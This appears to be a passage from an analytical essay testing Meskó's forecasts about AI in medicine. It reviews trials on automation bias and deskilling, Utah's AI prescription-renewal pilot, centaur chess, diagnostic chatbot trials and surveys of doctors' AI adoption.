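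A doctor who oversees software can be less accurate than the software and still be useful, provided they can tell when it is wrong. Suppose the software gets 90 cases out of 100 right. A doctor who corrects five of its ten mistakes but overrules ten of its correct answers brings the total down to 85. If the doctor corrects the same five mistakes but overrules only two correct answers, the total rises to 93.

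Doctors often fail to notice the mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, tested how 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. The doctors with correct advice scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for those with flawed advice.

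About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the advice even though it was optional, according to NEJM Clinician. That looks more like Premature Overreliance than a Human Bottleneck, although doctors who have taken an AI course may be keener on AI than most. The trial was small, the cases were fictitious, and a system that is wrong half the time is much worse than a hospital would accept. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

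Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers.

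Evidence from a working clinic is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomised trial, researchers looked for signs that doctors had simply adopted a chatbot's assessments and found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had its help and those who did not. However, this result may also mean that the chatbot did not improve the doctors' decisions.

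### Losing the skill to check

Doctors can oversee AI only while they can still do the work themselves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied this at four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Zhou (2025) summarises the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without the software.

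The study was observational, so differences between the earlier and later patients may explain part of the drop. Zhou notes that the paper does not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could also have affected the result. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2 per cent after it was withdrawn, which was not a significant change. Inexperienced doctors' performance did not change significantly either.

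Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors lost skill only temporarily, because they were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured them. If they are right, doctors at a hospital that gives up its software would regain their skill. But Meskó expects AI to stay, so the Polish conditions are closer to the future he describes. In randomised trials doctors find more adenomas with AI than without it, so patients may still be better off overall. But doctors who rely on the software may become worse at spotting the growths it misses.

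### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

Utah has agreed to let software renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, although the programme had not reached that stage by July 2026. The state announced the agreement with a company called Doctronic on 6 January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the programme as the first state-approved one in the country that lets AI legally take part in medical decisions about renewals. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does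 not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

The software can only renew drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. According to Healthesystems, doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July 2026, but that the company expected to move to full automation soon.

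In the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. For every 100 requests, the software would therefore have renewed six or seven prescriptions against a doctor's judgment. The sample was small, the doctors worked for Doctronic, and a disagreement does not prove that the software was wrong.

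Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the programme. The board's head, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues had learned of it from the news. In its letter, the Utah Medical Board (2026) argued that at every refill a clinician needs to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without these checks, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

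Doctronic's answer to Meskó's question about who is accountable is the company itself. It has bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, and Oskowitz of Doctronic told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk". A company can therefore accept legal responsibility without a doctor making the decision. Insurance can compensate a patient after harm but doesn't help detect a side effect early.

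Utah also shows how hard it is to separate the administration that AI should take over from the judgment that doctors should keep, a distinction Meskó's 2019 essay depends on. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* calls routine renewals "administrative work", while the medical board considers them clinical. The board may be right about what a renewal *should* involve, but a fair test would compare the software with what busy doctors actually do with refill requests.

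## Whether doctors who use AI will replace those who do not

Meskó's second claim, that doctors who use AI will replace doctors who do not, is about competition between doctors, whereas Utah's medical board was defending doctors against software. The claim depends on three conditions. Doctors who use AI must do better or faster work than doctors who do not. Employers or patients must notice the difference and choose accordingly. Doctors who use AI must also add something that AI lacks on its own, because otherwise a hospital that can do without doctors who avoid AI can probably do without those who use it too.

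Meskó mostly argues that doctors add something. His fifth reason why AI won't replace physicians rests on the idea that humans and technology are strongest together. In the November 2026 revision, he still supports that idea with a 2016 cancer study and chess.

### An 85 per cent fall in error

Meskó writes that when researchers combined a computer's predictions with a pathologist's diagnoses of breast cancer, the human error rate fell by 85 per cent. The figure comes from *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang, Khosla and colleagues, 2016). (This is Aditya Khosla, then a computer scientist at MIT, not the investor.) The team had won a contest to build software that detects breast cancer in images of lymph nodes, where the disease often spreads first. The organisers supplied 400 slides from two Dutch hospitals, 270 to train the software and 130 to test it. The software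 estimated the chance of a tumour in each small square of a slide, combined the estimates into a heat map, and used the map to calculate one probability for the whole slide. A pathologist examined the same test slides separately.

The contest scored both by the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen slide with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen slide without it. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect reader earns 1. The software scored 0.925, the pathologist 0.966 and the two combined 0.995. Wang and colleagues subtracted each score from 1 and called the result an error rate. The pathologist's error was 3.4 per cent and the combined error 0.52 per cent, about 85 per cent lower.

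That is a large improvement, but it measures how often the reader would rank a pair of slides in the wrong order, not how many patients get a wrong diagnosis. It also comes from only one pathologist and 130 slides. Meskó adds that the score for locating tumours also rose, but Wang and colleagues give a combined score only for classifying slides.

The pathologist also did not work with the software. The researchers merged the two sets of answers afterwards, so the pathologist could not overrule a correct answer or accept a wrong one. The combination worked because the two made different mistakes. The result shows that a human and a machine can complement each other, which is necessary for Meskó's argument, but doctors who use AI in a clinic also have to decide whether to trust the software's answer or their own.

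### Chess with a computer's help

Meskó's older example was a 2014 chess tournament. He wrote in 2017 that centaurs (humans with a computer's help) beat computers playing alone by 53 games to 42. Those figures were points, not wins, from partway through the tournament. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported a score of 53.5 to 42.5 after 18 of 29 rounds, with each draw counting as half a point for each side. The centaurs had won 24 games, lost 13 and drawn 59.

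Even that lead was partly due to luck, because the centaurs had the white pieces, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. They won 20 games with White, but with Black they won four and lost nine. One privately developed program on powerful hardware broke even with them over 30 games. A centaur team won the tournament, as The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reported, but most of the entrants were centaurs.

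Nickel, who directed the tournament, also listed what the humans contributed. They could compare several programs, choose between moves the computer rated equally, and plan for the later stages of a game. But they also used up time, made mistakes operating the programs, and interrupted calculations that would have found a better move. On balance, the humans helped only slightly in 2014.

In a 2017 tournament of the same kind, however, a program playing alone finished first and the best centaur third. By that year, programs had surpassed even the best human-computer teams, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), although the former world champion Garry Kasparov still believed that a centaur with a good operator could win.

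In the revised article, Meskó instead points out that people did not stop playing chess when a computer beat Kasparov, that more than 600 million people now play daily, and that AI has become an indispensable tool for players and coaches. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people stop doing things that machines do better. It doesn't support the second claim much, because people play chess for pleasure and it doesn't matter to anyone else if they play badly, while patients want the right diagnosis.

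### Two trials of doctors with a chatbot

The revised article also cites the randomised trial in which AI alone scored higher than doctors using it. Meskó's numbers match those in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026).

They recruited 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine and more than half still in specialist training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to analyse the case, compare its view with the doctor's, and criticise both. They assigned the doctors to one of two ways of working:

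- **AI first.** 27 doctors gave the case to the AI and read its analysis before writing their own answer.
- **AI second.** 43 doctors answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then showed the AI their answer and could revise it after reading the reply.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors, AI second | 82% |
| Doctors, AI first | 85% |
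| AI alone | 87% |

The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75 per cent comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's opinion, so part of their improvement to 82 per cent may come from looking at the case again. The 85 per cent came from different doctors, so it doesn't have this problem. The 90 per cent that Meskó quotes for AI alone is probably a median, because Everett and colleagues give a median of 89.5 and an average of 87.

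"Accuracy" is also a loose word for these scores, because graders marked each case out of 19 and only two points were for the final diagnosis. Most of the rest were for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each, which suits a chatbot that writes thorough lists. But the doctors also improved on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient. After they saw the AI's opinion, their scores for these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

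The trial is fairly good evidence that doctors do better work with AI than without it, at least on written cases. An earlier trial shows that access to AI doesn't automatically help. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave the same six cases to 50 doctors in late 2023 and let half of them use ordinary ChatGPT. The median score was 76 per cent with ChatGPT and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. ChatGPT alone, with instructions that the researchers had carefully refined, scored 92 per cent.

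Neither trial found that doctors add anything to the AI. In the later one, the difference between AI alone and doctors with AI was not statistically significant, and the result for AI alone came from only 30 answers, so the doctors may have been just as good. But Meskó's argument requires doctors with AI to be better than AI alone at something. They may well be, since doctors in both trials received a finished history, examination and test results, which they would have had to gather in a real clinic. Both trials also used GPT-4, and models have improved considerably since. A doctor who added nothing to GPT-4 on a written case is unlikely to add more to its successors.

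### Khosla's second forecast

In August 2026 Vinod Khosla, whose 2012 forecast Meskó had rejected, published an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* with the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Neal Khosla and Abe Baker-Butler. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* directly disputes the assumption behind the second claim. The physician Robert Wachter had argued that doctors aided by AI would provide the best care and AI alone the "economy class". Khosla and his co-authors think AI alone will probably be better at the thinking parts of medicine, and that adding a doctor to correct its mistakes will make it worse.

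According to Medical Economics, they rely on a 2024 analysis that pooled 106 experiments on humans working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining the two improved on humans alone when the humans were better than the AI, but did worse than AI alone when the AI was better. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. One explanation is that people, especially highly trained experts, tend to override an algorithm even after being told it is more accurate.

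Meskó's own examples fit this pattern, which is awkward for his argument. In 2016 the pathologist was better than the software, and the two together did better than either alone. In 2014 teams of chess players and programs still had a slight advantage over programs alone, but it was gone a few years later. His evidence for collaboration comes from a period when the machine was the weaker partner or only about as good.

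The essay has weaknesses too. Most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, as its authors admit, and Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, which Neal Khosla runs. Their forecast is narrower than the one from 2012. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030 and accept that robots cannot yet do surgery or deliver babies.

John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that doctors "have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Most people probably would not. But someone with chest pain may need a person to put in a drip or open an artery, so the example is more persuasive for physical work than for a question about cholesterol.

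### Adoption is not displacement

Even if doctors who use AI do better work, they will replace other doctors only if patients or employers choose them. A patient usually can't tell whether a doctor consulted a chatbot before the appointment. An employer can count how many patients each doctor sees, but will find it harder to tell whose diagnoses were right.

In the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), 81 per cent of American doctors surveyed reported using AI in their practices, up from 38 per cent in 2023. The AMA questioned 1,692 doctors in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which relied on self-reports. Doctors had an average of 2.3 uses for AI, most often writing up care and summarising research, according to Fierce Healthcare. The survey counts a doctor who uses AI only to take notes as a user,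 though this is very different from working with AI on diagnoses, as doctors did in the trials.

These figures measure adoption, which seems to have happened mostly without displacement. The share of surveyed doctors who did not use AI fell from 62% in 2023 to 19% in 2026. If AI users had replaced the doctors who account for that drop, more than two fifths of American doctors would have lost their jobs in three years, and losses on that scale would have been widely noticed. Nearly all of these doctors must have started using AI themselves. Some may have done so because they feared that others would replace them, in which case Meskó's forecast served as advice and helped to prevent what it predicted.

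The survey doesn't show what happened to the doctors who still avoid AI. They could be losing patients, earning less or retiring early, or doing as well as everyone else. To find out, researchers would have to follow similar doctors who did and did not adopt AI for several years and compare their jobs, pay and patient numbers. Neither the AMA's survey nor the diagnostic trials did this, so they don't test whether doctors who use AI will replace those who do not.

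Current rules don't give doctors who use AI much of an advantage either. According to epocrates' summary of the *JAMA* essay, insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, and regulation and liability rules assume that a human is supervising. These rules give doctors the same protection from being replaced by software whether or not they use AI.

### Fewer doctors or more patients

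The second claim can also come true while the number of doctors falls, which Meskó's readers would not find reassuring. Suppose 100 doctors see 20 patients a day each, 2,000 in all. If AI lets each doctor see 25, then 80 doctors can do the same work. If the 20 who leave are those who refused to use AI, doctors who use it have replaced those who do not, and there are a fifth fewer doctors. If demand instead rises by a quarter, to 2,500 patients, all 100 doctors still have work, but only if each of them sees 25 patients a day.

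The work per doctor rose much more than this in one hospital system. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as the system introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The number of scans rose by 16 per cent, while the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patients' mortality did not change. Taken at face value, these figures imply that about two fifths fewer radiologists were reading scans each month.

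The study suggests that a hospital can concentrate this kind of reading among fewer doctors without obvious harm to patients, but it is not enough to conclude that AI made those radiologists unnecessary. The study was observational. The time taken to reach a diagnosis also stayed about the same, so the radiologists were not reading each scan faster. They may have read more scans for clots and fewer of other kinds, or the hospitals may have reorganised who reads what.

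Meskó answers the worry about jobs by pointing to a predicted shortage of 11 million health workers, a figure he attributes to the World Health Organization. In *Five Ideas*, he argues that training more people cannot close the gap indefinitely, because a country can educate, employ and retain only so many. If he is right, doctors who work faster will treat patients who now go without care. He was less hopeful in 2018, when he and colleagues wrote that AI would "probably not solve" the staffing crisis and was more likely to improve doctors' working conditions.

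The shortage is a good argument that AI will not replace doctors, but it weakens the claim that doctors who use AI will replace those who do not. A hospital that cannot fill its posts has little reason to dismiss a competent doctor who dislikes AI. The worldwide figure also includes nurses and other staff, and a shortage of nurses in one country does not protect doctors' jobs in another. Doctors who use AI are most likely to replace those who do not where doctors are plentiful and compete for work, which is also where AI is most likely to reduce their numbers.

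### When nearly every doctor uses AI

At 81 per cent adoption, the second claim already applies only to a minority of doctors, and if nearly every doctor uses AI it will apply to almost no one. It would then have to mean that doctors who use AI *well* will replace those who use it badly. That forecast is more interesting, but it needs an explanation of what using AI well involves. In 2017 Meskó asked doctors to learn the basics of how medical AI works and to keep looking for places where automation could help them.

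One candidate is skill in prompting, or writing the instructions and questions that a language model answers. Goh and colleagues thought training in prompting might explain the gap between their doctors and ChatGPT alone. Doctors who already used such models more than once a month scored five points higher with ChatGPT than similar doctors without it, while less frequent users gained nothing. But the groups were so small that these results could be due to chance.

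Goh and colleagues also suggested that hospitals could build good prompts into the software. Everett and colleagues did this, and their doctors improved on the same cases without having to become expert prompters. If software can supply this skill, a hospital may find it cheaper to buy better software than to look for doctors who are good at prompting.

Some of the skill is harder to build into the tool. Everett and colleagues told the AI to ignore the doctor's answer when forming its own opinion, but the answer still influenced it. In a sample of cases, the AI listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had seen them and 3 per cent of the time when it had not. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore ask for it before giving their own, although they may then copy the AI's.

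Doctors also need to know when to overrule AI. Some radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study rejected half the clots the software flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them, and they can't all have been right. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software had not found, neither radiologists nor the software found a clot in 54 per cent of follow-up scans within 30 days. The software may have been right the first time in many of those cases, though treatment can also dissolve a clot within a month.

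Players in correspondence chess have days to choose a move and may use any program, which makes the game an extreme case of what happens when everyone has the same help. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) described winning the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. A few years earlier, he could still beat opponents by researching positions more deeply than their programs did. He expects doctors, among others, to face similar stress in their profession within a decade.

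The next world final ended in August 2025 with ten players sharing the title. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, recorded 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins were due to the death of one player. Chess exaggerates the effect, because two players who make no mistakes will usually draw and everything about a position is on the board. A doctor can still do better than a colleague with the same software by noticing a symptom the patient didn't mention, though good doctors had that advantage before AI.
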